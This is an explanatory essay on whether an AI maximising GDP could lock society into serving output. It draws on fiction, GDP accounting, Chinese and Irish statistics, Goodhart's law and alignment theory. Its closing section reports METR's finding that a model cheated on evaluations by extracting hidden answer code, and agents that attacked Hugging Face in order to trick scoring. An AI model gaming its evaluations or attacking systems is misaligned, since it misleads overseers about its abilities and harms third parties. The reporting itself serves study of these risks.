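# Could an AI that maximises GDP lock society into serving the economy?

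## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

The GDP-maximiser scenario is a hypothetical way for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go badly wrong without attacking anybody. A government puts an AI in charge of production and judges it by gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. Output rises, but it would rise faster if shops and factories never closed, so public holidays are abolished, and then the limits on working hours. Data centres and power stations replace farmland and parks because they earn more per hectare. Schools drop subjects that do not raise earnings. When courts and planning boards hold up a project, parliament reduces their powers, and the next quarter's figures improve as a result. Each step has an economic justification and makes somebody richer. Decades later, most people want to live differently, but they depend on the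 system they would have to switch off for their food, income and information.

Economists define GDP as the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a period. "Final" means bought by the end user: a loaf counts, while the flour that the baker bought does not count again, since the price of the loaf already includes it. The same total comes out of adding up what everyone spends:

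GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Consumption is what households buy, investment is mostly what firms spend on machines and buildings, and net exports are exports minus imports. Consumption is the only large term that directly includes households, so a country can raise its GDP by selling its people more or by building more machines.

A *maximiser* is a system that always prefers more of one quantity, however much it already has. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is not a maximiser, because it stops the heating when the room reaches that temperature. Most families and many firms are not maximisers either; they look for a big enough house or a decent return, and then turn to other things. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what people want. Exam results stand in for learning, and GDP, which a statistics office can conveniently publish every three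 months, often stands in for prosperity. People including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in his essay "What failure looks like" (2019), worry about a system that maximises a proxy.

This mismatch is usually called an *alignment* problem. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe it as the challenge of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, without unintended harm. They then apply the same standard to the economy. In this wider sense, alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what the people it serves want.

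*Lock-in* is a state of society that has become very hard or impossible for the people in it to reverse. An arrangement is not locked in just because changing it would be expensive or inconvenient. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. The switch was expensive and took years to prepare, but a government that wanted it could make it happen.

### One AI with a goal, or many rivals without one

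The story above is the *single-maximiser version*, in which somebody gives one powerful AI the goal of maximising output. In the *competitive version*, firms and states compete, and each hands more decisions to AI because its rivals do. Whatever produces more grows at the expense of whatever produces less, just as a shop that closes on Sundays loses customers to one that stays open. No AI aims to maximise output for the whole society. Andrew Critch's "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another, is an example of this version, as is the economic argument of the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025).

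It matters which version is meant, mainly because they call for different remedies. If somebody wrote the goal, people can in principle rewrite it, as long as the system still lets them. In the competitive version nobody wrote the goal, and a state that holds back its own firms may lose the market to its neighbours, so a remedy would have to bind rivals jointly. "Maximise" also applies more loosely in this version, because companies pursue profit and states pursue revenue and military strength. Any rise in GDP is a by-product.

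### Two stories from the 1950s

In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague", published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in April 1954, robots have made goods so plentiful that the difficulty is getting rid of them. The government therefore issues ration stamps that oblige people to use goods up, and anyone who falls short receives more stamps as a penalty (Delaney, *Midas World by Frederik Pohl*, 2019). The poor struggle in mansions full of possessions, while the people at the top, according to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), have the privilege of living in a one-room house, perhaps without a car.

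The hero, Morey Fry, is poor. He works one day a week and looks forward to it, because he spends the rest of his time consuming. In the text printed in *The Best of Frederik Pohl* (1975), his boss reprimands him for using only 51 per cent of his textile ration, 67 per cent of his food and 30 per cent of his amusements, and reminds him that "Consuming is everybody's duty." Households hand in their ration books every month as proof, and inspectors use X-rays and chemicals to check some of them for forgery. On his working day Fry designs a game machine with more than eighteen thousand moving parts, which other people will presumably have to consume as part of their quotas.

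The reviewer at Black Gate remarks that the story "doesn't seem completely logical", and the obvious objection is that a government with too many goods could make fewer. Pohl's answer is that society has become dependent on plenty, which the narrator calls "a habit-forming drug", and cannot taper off. Fry finally becomes a hero by setting robots to consume the goods. This happy ending is awkward, because if robots can wear out the shoes, people never had to wear them to meet the quotas.

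Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) starts from roughly that point. Five years after the start of a global war, a worldwide network of automatic factories still delivers food, clothing and razor blades to the survivors, who would rather run the machines themselves. When they smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. They get a response only when they complain that the milk is "pizzled", a nonsense word that isn't in the network's vocabulary. The machine that comes to investigate recites the shutdown rule: the factories will stop once their production merely duplicates production from outside. Nobody outside can produce anything to meet that condition, because the network controls all the equipment.

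Meanwhile the factories have used up half a dozen basic minerals, and their designers gave them priority over people for the rest. To turn the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories against each other, the survivors pile up tungsten, which both factories are short of, where their territories overlap. The two factories go to war and line up allies. Deliveries of consumer goods stop. Over a year later the survivors are independent and rely on horse-drawn carts, handmade tools and ragged fields. Deep inside the wrecked Kansas City factory, they break into a sealed level where an assembly line is still running. It is firing out pellets of microscopic machinery, which land and start building new factories.

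"Autofac" contains both versions of the scenario. It begins with one network following a fixed instruction and ends with rival networks fighting over materials. The rivalry eliminates consumer goods first. Pohl's society forces up the consumption term in the GDP formula, while Dick's factories end up producing only weapons and more factories.

The two writers worked out, decades before anyone had a technical reason to care, that an economy devoted to production might force people to consume or do without consumers. Neither story is a forecast. Pohl had worked as an advertising copywriter, and the critic M. J. Ryder, in a passage quoted in the blog entry *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016), connects his story with early post-war worries about mass consumption.

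### From paperclips to GDP

The maximiser thought experiment comes from Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, a superintelligent AI has the single goal of amassing as many paperclips as possible. The AI improves itself to get more of them, resists every attempt to divert it, and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. People die because the resources they live on can also make paperclips, not because the AI is malicious.

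Paperclips are a deliberately silly choice. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry by several authors, explains that nobody is likely to build an AI with that goal and that the goal carries little emotional charge. GDP differs on both counts, since governments already pursue it and voters punish them when it falls. It is also a measure of human welfare, a type of goal that the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* discusses separately. The wiki's example is an AI that increases the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, by reshaping human faces. On this view, maximising any such proxy would end much as maximising paperclips does, unless the goal includes the whole range of human values. That is a strong claim, and it seems to presuppose an enormously powerful optimiser, since a weak one would increase smiles by ordinary means such as telling jokes.

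Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes something closer to the economy, a society of economic and technical marvels with nobody left to benefit from them, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". It arises from competition among digital minds, in which whatever works most efficiently displaces everything else, so it belongs to the competitive version of the scenario. It is also more extreme than the GDP scenario needs to be, because Bostrom's society has no conscious beings, whereas the GDP scenario can include billions of people as long as the economy no longer runs for their benefit.

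*Artificial Intelligence and the Utility Monster* (2018), an essay in Resilience by Carey King, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explicitly substitutes GDP for paperclips as the thing an AI maximises. The title refers to Robert Nozick's utility monster, a creature that gets more happiness out of each resource than anyone else does, so a rule of maximising total happiness would give it everything. King asks whether anyone could tell a world run by a superintelligent GDP maximiser from the world of 2018, and he suggests some signs. Statisticians might add prostitution and drug sales to GDP when growth flagged. Governments might cut corporate taxes to spur investment in capital instead of spending on education, life expectancy might fall, and people might drive wherever an algorithm sent them. In King's picture, this doesn't require an AI, because markets and prices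 already do the optimising.

One could probably tell if a true GDP maximiser were running society. Rich countries forgo a lot of output. They keep weekends, pensions, national parks and limits on night work, even though scrapping some of these would very likely raise GDP, and a true maximiser would have scrapped them. King's signs also have more ordinary explanations, such as lobbying. His essay does establish that the pressure he describes exists and that it acts through people who are each responding sensibly to prices.

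O'Neill and colleagues bring the comparison back to AI. They worry about artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They argue that if developers build it in an economy whose goal is endless growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", and humanity could be lost as a result. They credit an earlier study by Pueyo with a similar warning, about superintelligence emerging in a neoliberal regime. Their remedy includes replacing optimisation with *satisficing*, which means seeking enough of something and then stopping.

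The scenario's weak point is the step from the economy's goal to the AI's goal. Developers train their systems to predict text, satisfy users and complete tasks, and none is known to train a system to raise national output. But buyers and investors who want growth determine which systems get funded and copied. This selection supports the competitive version of the scenario more than the version in which a single AI is programmed to maximise GDP.

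### What has to be true

For the scenario to end in catastrophe, five claims have to hold together.

1. *Somebody aims AI at output, or competition selects AI for it.* The single-maximiser version needs a deliberate choice by someone with the power to make it. The competitive version needs only that the more productive systems spread faster than the others.

2. *Output comes apart from welfare.* If GDP went on tracking how well people live, a society rebuilt around it would have little to complain of.

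3. *Society reorganises around output.* A faulty measure does limited harm while it governs a few factories. It has to reach working time, land, schooling and law. The claim leaves open whether people stay on as compulsory customers, as in Pohl, or drop out of the circuit, the possibility that the blogger Scott Alexander called an "ascended economy".

4. *People cannot undo the change.* Industrial Britain put children to work in its mills for very long hours, and Parliament eventually restricted the practice. Without lock-in the scenario describes a bad period of that kind, which later generations repair.

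5. *The result is catastrophic.* Bostrom (2009) defines an existential disaster as one that either causes the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The scenario has to qualify under the second half of that definition, with people still alive. A starving population shut out of a rich economy for good would presumably qualify. A comfortable one that has lost its say is a harder case, and people who agree on every fact about it could still disagree, because the answer depends on how much they think self-government is worth.

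## How can GDP rise while people's lives get worse?

GDP can rise while people's lives get worse because, with a few exceptions, it measures only production that somebody pays for. More paid production raises GDP whether or not it makes anyone better off.

### What counts and what doesn't

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains in *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) that GDP is *value added*, which is total output minus the goods and services that producers use up in making it. If a miller grows his own wheat and sells flour to a baker for 1 dollar, and the baker sells the loaf for 3 dollars, the miller has added 1 dollar and the baker 2. These add up to the price of the loaf. If the miller raises his price to 2 dollars and the loaf still sells for 3, the baker earns less but GDP doesn't change.

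Firms therefore can't raise GDP just by selling each other more inputs. They also have to produce more final goods or services. In an automated network such as Critch's production web, that final output could be machines or exports that no household wants.

The sale price of an existing asset doesn't count towards GDP either. When a family sells a 1970 house for 500,000 dollars, no new house has been produced, so GDP includes only the estate agent's and lawyers' fees for their work that year. The same goes for shares and second-hand cars. A boom in land prices makes landowners richer, but it raises GDP only if people then buy or build more.

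### Ways to raise GDP

GDP rises when a country produces more, which is usually good for people. But a country can also produce more by working longer hours, and GDP doesn't subtract the free time people lose. *Beyond GDP* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) points out that long hours and high investment both raise GDP per person but have drawbacks that GDP leaves out. In the figures it uses, Americans worked 877 hours a year per head of population and the French 535. French GDP per person was 67 per cent of the American level in 2005, and some of that gap existed because French people took more time off.

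GDP can also rise when unpaid work moves into the market. The international rules for national accounts leave out most unpaid household services, such as cooking and looking after one's own children. Suppose two families each have a parent at home with a small child, and each parent agrees to look after the other family's child for 20,000 dollars a year. Each family earns an extra 20,000 dollars and spends it on childcare, so neither has more money. The children get the same hours of care, though no longer from their own parents, and GDP is 40,000 dollars higher. If the families owe tax on the new earnings, both are worse off than before.

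Most real shifts, unlike this one, add some output. For example, a parent who pays for a nursery usually does so to take a job. Even then, the rise in GDP overstates the gain, because it counts the parent's new output and the nursery's fees but doesn't subtract the care the parent has stopped giving.

Repairing damage can also raise GDP. When a storm tears the roofs off a town, GDP counts the new roofs but doesn't subtract the old ones, because it covers only this year's production and the old roofs were built in earlier years. People often illustrate this with the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled eleven million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. *Aligned to Whom*, a Substack essay by cymposium, says the disaster raised American GDP by close to two billion dollars. The essay gives no source, and there is reason to doubt the figure. Insofar as Exxon paid contractors to clean the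 rocks, the payments were a business cost, like a baker's flour, so the contractors' value added rose and Exxon's fell by the same amount.

Damage is more likely to raise GDP when a household or a government pays for the repair, because they are final buyers. Even then, the repair has to add to their total spending. If a family cancels a domestic holiday to pay a roofer, GDP stays roughly the same.

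GDP counts a new machine in full in the year it is built. It is "gross" because statisticians don't subtract wear and tear, so replacing a worn-out machine adds as much as installing an extra one. This matters for equipment that ages quickly. The Irish Times' *Noisy headline data underlines uselessness of traditional measures for Irish economy* (2026) reports that a boom in Irish investment in late 2025 and early 2026 came partly from equipment for AI data centres. It quotes Conor O'Toole of the Economic and Social Research Institute, who called this "high depreciation investment" because microchips need replacing very soon. Ireland imports this equipment, so buying it raises investment and imports equally, and at first GDP doesn't change. In a country that made its own chips, every round of replacements would count as output, even if the number of working chips never grew.

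Statisticians can change the reported growth rate by changing how they adjust for prices and quality, even if the economy stays the same. To calculate real growth, they measure the growth in spending on output and subtract inflation. If spending grows by 5 per cent and prices by 3 per cent, real growth is about 2 per cent. If they decide that a third of the price increase paid for better products, inflation falls to 2 per cent and real growth rises to about 3 per cent. Such decisions are often right, because phones and medicines do improve, and ignoring the improvement would understate growth. But they require judgement, so whoever makes them can raise the reported growth rate.

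The easiest way to raise reported GDP is to falsify the data behind it. Statistics offices rely on what firms and local authorities report, and some of these have an interest in what the figures show.

### Governments that steered by a number

China has rewarded officials for growth on a larger scale than any other country. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the careers of the top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. The better a province's economy performed, the more likely its leaders were to be promoted and the less likely they were to lose their posts. This is a correlation, and capable leaders may have achieved both growth and promotion. Even so, ambitious officials presumably concluded that growth would help their careers.

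If everyone counted honestly, the GDPs of China's provinces would add up to roughly the national figure. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the provincial total was 4 to 6 per cent below national GDP in the mid-1990s, rose above it after 2003, and was about 5 per cent above it from 2006. Local governments fund the local statistical bureaus and decide who gets promoted in them, so a bureau chief took a risk by reporting figures that disappointed the governor.

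On the production side, all of the excess was in industry. On the spending side, it was in investment, where local figures exceeded national ones by about 13 per cent of GDP in 2016, partly offset by lower local figures for net exports. The consumption figures matched almost exactly, so the extra growth the provinces reported was in factories and building projects rather than in what households bought.

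China's National Bureau of Statistics knew about the bias and corrected for it with data of its own. Chen and colleagues tested the corrections by comparing reported output with value-added tax receipts, since firms have little reason to pay tax on sales they never made. They also worked out how local GDP had moved with night-time lights, electricity use, rail freight and other indicators before 2008, and used that relationship to estimate GDP afterwards. By both methods, the bureau's corrections were about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small from then on. By the tax method, annual growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate. Official growth averaged roughly 8 per cent a year then, so most of the growth was real.

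Other autocracies besides China also appear to exaggerate their growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with the growth of night-time light in satellite images, which a government can't easily fake. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. The gap persisted when he allowed for many differences between economies that could make autocracies give off less light for each unit of output. It was also larger where the incentive to exaggerate was stronger.

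Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy, in *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, that autocratic governments leave the trade figures alone, because trading partners have their own, and inflate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check. The Chinese provinces did something similar with investment. People under pressure to produce a number seem to cheat where checking is weakest.

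False figures waste money and mislead investors, but they don't necessarily hurt people directly, the way grain quotas did in Mao Zedong's China. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Most of the dead lived in the countryside, where the food was grown.

China's 1959 harvest was about 15 per cent smaller per person than the year before, and the state took a larger share of it than usual. Even so, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that the countryside kept enough grain for about 2,329 calories per person per day, well above the paper's minimum of 804 for staying alive. People starved despite this average, so some places must have had far too little food.

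They then found that more people died in the regions that grew more grain per head, but only in the famine years. They attribute this to how the state set its quotas. It fixed each region's delivery in advance, based on past harvests, and demanded a larger share from fertile regions. Weak administration and political tension made the state slow to change the quotas when a harvest failed.

This could starve the most fertile places. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone needs 100 units of grain a year to live and work normally. Planners expect a fertile region to grow 200 units per person and set its quota at 100. They expect a poorer region to grow 110 and set its quota at 10. Both harvests then fall by a fifth. The fertile region harvests 160 units per person, hands over 100 and keeps 60. The poorer region harvests 88, hands over 10 and keeps 78.

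Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Other causes may include the political zeal of provincial leaders and the transfer of farm workers to industry. Because officials exaggerated harvests at the time, the researchers reconstructed them from weather records and the suitability of the land. They also checked the pattern of deaths against the 1990 census, which shows conspicuously few people born in the worst-hit counties.

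The famine is an imperfect precedent for the GDP scenario. The planners weren't maximising GDP, and the quota system was deadly mainly because it was rigid. As in the scenario, though, the authorities kept acting on a figure after it no longer matched what was in the fields. They had also banned private grain stores and private trade, and stopped peasants from moving away, so people who could see that the figure was wrong had few ways to save themselves.

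### Ireland and the crash of 2008

GDP can be a misleading measure in democracies too, though usually with much milder results. In July 2016 Ireland announced that its economy had grown by 26.3 per cent in 2015. Several multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to the country, largely because of its low corporation tax. If such a company then paid a contractor abroad to make its products, the profit from selling them counted as Irish output. The government told the Irish parliament that the rise came from changes like these and from aircraft leasing, and that these had no direct bearing on jobs or wealth for Irish citizens (Oireachtas, 2016).

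The figures below come from the OECD's note and from the Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016).

| Ireland, 2014 to 2015 | Change |
|---|---|
| GDP, current prices | +32.4% |
| GDP, after inflation | +26.3% |
| Net national income, current prices | +6.4% |
| Household disposable income, after inflation | +4.6% |
| Personal consumption | +4.5% |
| Employment | +2.6% |

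Net national income is what remains for a country's residents after depreciation and payments to foreign owners. According to a Central Statistics Office table, GDP in current prices rose by 62.6 billion euros, from 193.2 to 255.8 billion, while net national income rose by only 8.7 billion. Nearly all the rest of the GDP increase went to owners abroad or covered depreciation.

The OECD defends the method. It argues that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought the same patents, and that there would arguably have been little dispute about the figures if the multinationals had moved physical equipment to Ireland instead. But it objects to using GDP as a measure of living standards. In 2014, before the jump, Irish GDP per person was already 24 percentage points above the OECD average, while household disposable income per person was 22 points below it.

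Ireland now publishes alternatives to GDP that remove the largest distortions. GDP grew by 8.0 per cent in 2025, modified national income by 4.7 per cent and personal spending by 2.6 per cent, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026). Part of the GDP growth came from drug companies rushing exports to the United States ahead of tariffs. As the rush unwound, GDP fell by 7.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish economy contracts by 7.1% in first quarter as export surge unwinds* (2026), while domestic demand grew slightly. GDP then rose by more than 10 per cent in the second quarter. People's lives did not change that much in those six months, and the government prefers to use modified domestic demand. The Irish case is therefore evidence of how far GDP can drift from household incomes even when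 a government knows not to rely on it.

The best-known official critique of GDP came just after the financial crisis of 2008. The French president Nicolas Sarkozy had asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on how to measure economic performance and social progress. Its 2009 report warned that GDP doesn't measure whether growth can last, and recommended a dashboard of indicators.

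*The measurement of economic downturns*, a chapter in the OECD's later successor to that report, argues that GDP made the economy look healthier than it was, both before the crash and in the recovery. American growth before the crash rested on private debt and a housing bubble, which led households and firms to spend more than they should have. Afterwards, GDP missed much of the damage. People who lose their jobs rate their lives lower even after researchers allow for the lost income, and workers who start their careers in a recession earn less for years. The chapter suggests that governments might have responded more strongly if better figures had made the damage visible.

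This last claim is hard to test. The chapter also weakens it somewhat by acknowledging that most of the data needed to spot the danger existed before the crisis, and that too many analysts didn't look beyond GDP.

### Across countries, GDP tracks welfare closely

None of this makes GDP a bad guide to how well people live. Jones and Klenow constructed a broader measure of welfare that includes consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They imagine a person who is about to live a whole life as a random inhabitant of some country, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor, or how long she will live. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make a life in the United States exactly as attractive to her. This fraction, λ, is the country's welfare relative to the United States. In the simplest version of their model:

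log λ = u × (e − e_US) / e_US + log(c / c_US) + [v(l) − v(l_US)] − ½ (σ² − σ²_US)

Here e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life, c is average consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure, and σ² is how unequally consumption is spread. Terms without a subscript refer to the country in question. Longer lives, more consumption and more leisure raise welfare, and inequality lowers it.

France did much better on this measure than on GDP. Its consumption per person was 60 per cent of the American level, but lower mortality, lower inequality and more leisure each added roughly ten percentage points, bringing French welfare to 92 per cent. Most developing countries did worse on this measure than on income, mainly because people there died younger.

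Even so, welfare and GDP per person had a correlation of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. GDP growth also understated progress from the 1980s to the mid-2000s. Welfare grew by an average of 3.1 per cent a year, faster than the 2.1 per cent growth in income, largely because people were living longer. Anyone who argues that growth is bad for people has to explain these results, which anecdotes about oil spills don't do.

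The correlation can hold despite large errors for individual countries. Among the 13 countries with detailed household data, the median gap between the two measures was about 35 per cent. Incomes differ between countries by much more than that, so a country can be a third better or worse off than its GDP suggests and still be in about the right place on the chart. GDP reliably distinguishes rich countries from poor ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two policies in the same country, which is what a government steering by GDP would use it for.

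Jones and Klenow say their welfare measure omits the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and that life expectancy is a very imperfect stand-in for health. A later study, *Air quality in welfare accounting*, found that leaving out the environment can make a country's welfare look substantially better or worse than it is. Jones and Klenow add in their 2016 appendix that the measure assumes that leisure and mortality at each age stay fixed, so it suits a country in a steady state better than one in upheaval. Political freedom is the most important omission for the GDP scenario, because a population could lose its say over how society runs without any change in its welfare score.

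### Why the link may not hold under pressure

The correlation between GDP and quality of life comes from countries where GDP was one aim among many. Voters, unions, churches and courts had blocked many of the options that would have raised output at people's expense. Growth came mostly from the remaining options, such as better tools, schooling and clean water, which also benefit people. A system that pursued output alone would remove those limits and choose among options that no country in the sample has tried.

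Suppose a ministry has a list of 1,000 possible projects. Of these, 999 raise output by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, and each benefits people by as much as it raises output. The remaining project raises output by 11 points and harms people by 11 points. The correlation between output and benefit is about 0.97, close to the figure that Jones and Klenow found. A ministry that picks projects at random, whether from the whole list or from the half with higher output, will almost certainly do people some good. A ministry that always picks the project with the highest output will choose the harmful one. It couldn't detect this problem from the correlation, because one project in a thousand barely affects it.

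This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. The example gets this result by assuming that a harmful project is at the top of the list, and whether real economies offer such projects is an empirical question. The childcare swap and the Chinese provincial accounts suggest that there are at least some easy ways to raise the figure that do people no good. Finding them takes effort, and a more capable optimiser would presumably find more of them.

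The historical cases can't show how bad this could get, because all these governments still depended on people. The Chinese state in the late 1950s took as much grain as it could, but it meant to leave farm workers enough to go on working. When hunger weakened them, the harvest of 1960 fell again. The government sent workers back from the cities to their villages, cut urban rations and let households cook their own food. In 1961 it moved large amounts of grain into the countryside and began to import more grain than it exported. These measures came horribly late, and one reason they came at all was that starving farmers couldn't deliver grain. Another was that the rural population was the regime's political base, so its anger mattered.

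Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that this dependence could disappear if AI systems did most of the work. Output could then grow without human labour, and wages would no longer reliably give people a share of it. AI could also become very good at satisfying wants it had helped create, so even rising consumption would be weaker evidence that people were living better. The paper makes a conceptual argument and offers no new data or forecast. But the correction in China worked partly through the harvest, and in an economy that no longer needed farmers, a famine would not have reduced output.

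## What does a powerful optimiser do with a single metric, and would a better metric help?

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe that arises because some of the things people want are much easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages on him and keep whichever works. But the campaigner can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, because she wouldn't see the results in time to learn from them.

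The essay also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their real control over resources. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so Christiano expects it to speed up progress towards whatever people can easily measure. Goals that are hard to measure depend on people thinking and talking about the future they want, and he expects this reasoning to have less and less influence on where society goes.

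In his story, profit is the measure of how well companies serve their customers, and companies eventually earn most of it by manipulating those customers and capturing regulators. Police forces make people feel safer by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. For a while the public copes by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. But the system eventually becomes too complex for anyone to work out the next correction by thinking it through. People then hand that job to machine learning too, which again pursues something measurable.

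GDP fits this story well. Christiano lists "appear to be prosperous" among the easily measured goals, so the figures would keep looking good, and he thinks people would in fact get richer for a while. Well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Nobody in the story tells an AI to maximise national output, so it describes the competitive version.

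The essay contains no data and no formal model. It rests on a prediction that AI will help people more with measurable goals than with hard-to-measure ones. This is hard to check, because progress on hard-to-measure goals is difficult to measure. AI might also make people better at understanding candidates, laws and their own interests.

### A theorem about what the metric leaves out

Employers have long had a similar problem, because a contract can't mention everything they want. An employee who does exactly what the contract rewards may neglect the rest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when an AI's goal is incomplete.

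In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The goal they give the AI covers only some of them. The attributes share a limited capacity, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum it can't fall below.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI optimises until the world stops changing, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if a missing attribute were still above that value, the AI could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed capacity for something the goal includes, so the world would still be changing.

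This needn't be harmful, because a floor may be comfortable. A further theorem gives two conditions under which it is harmful. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly the case when people gain less and less from each extra unit of anything. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. When both conditions hold, people end up below any given level of welfare, including the one they started from, whatever method of optimisation the AI uses.

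### A society with 100 units to spend

For example, suppose a society has 100 units of land, labour and materials. It can use them for market goods, m, which count towards GDP, or for unpriced goods, n, such as free time, unpaid care and open country. Each unit of resources yields one unit of goods, so m + n can't exceed 100. Welfare is ln m + ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises with either quantity, but an extra unit adds more when there is less of that good. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much welfare as going from 50 to 100.

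At the start, society has 20 units each of m and n, and 60 units of resources lie idle. An AI then takes over with the goal of maximising m. It uses the idle resources first, and when they run out, it starts converting n into m.

| Market goods, m | Unpriced goods, n | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 95 | 5 | 6.16 |
| 96 | 4 | 5.95 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

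Output quadruples in the first stage, and people are much better off. It then rises another 24 per cent, from 80 to 99, and welfare falls below its starting level. The best division would have been 50 of each, for a welfare of 7.82, but the AI had no reason to aim for it.

Nothing in the first stage indicates that the second is coming. While m rises from 20 to 80, output and welfare always rise together, so anyone who checked the metric against people's lives during those years would conclude that it was an excellent measure of welfare.

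The outcome depends heavily on the floor for n. If the law reserved 5 units for n that the AI couldn't reallocate, the AI would stop at 95 and 5, and people would still be slightly better off than at the start.

The best objection to the example is that the total can grow. Suppose the AI invents so much that society has 1,000 units instead of 100. It would then choose 999 units of market goods and 1 of unpriced goods. Welfare would be 6.91, which is higher than at the start but far below the 12.43 from an equal division. In this formula, enough market goods can make up for almost any loss of unpriced ones. That may be acceptable for open country, but people might refuse to give up breathable air or the right to vote for any amount of market goods, and a logarithm can't represent such a refusal.

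### When output needs the things it leaves out

The theorem assumes that keeping more of an unmeasured good always leaves less room for the measured ones. That is often false, because workers who are healthy, rested and educated produce more.

Suppose that n stands for health and schooling, and that each unit of resources spent on production now yields n/50 units of market goods. The AI maximises (100 − n) × n/50. If it cuts n to 1, it gets only about 2 units of market goods, because hardly anyone is fit to work. With n at 20 it gets 32, and with n at 50 it gets the maximum of 50. It therefore spends half of society's resources on people, purely to raise output. Welfare is 7.82, close to the maximum of 7.99.

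This is probably one reason growth has been good for people so far. But the protection covers schooling and health only up to the point where they stop paying for themselves, and it doesn't cover a long retirement. Once machines have replaced the workers, the AI goes back to choosing 99 and 1.

A metric can also have errors that do little damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a metric as the true goal plus an error, and examines what happens to the goal as an optimiser pushes the metric higher. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising, which the paper calls the benign case. The metric becomes nearly useless for ranking the very best options, but those options are still better than the rest.

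The outcome is different when extreme errors are fairly common and the largest ones occur where the goal does worst. Pushing the metric higher then drives the goal towards its minimum. In an economy, the projects that raise GDP most would then mostly be the ones that do people the least good. Nobody knows whether this is true of real economic policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest measuring how common extreme errors are in practice, which for GDP would mean studying many individual policies rather than comparing countries.

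### Do today's AI systems pursue the score?

Some of them do, at least in tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR reports its results as a *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It isn't a measure of how long the model can keep working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

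GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts. If they count as failures, it is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a margin of error of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate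 isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

Later in the summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated AI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

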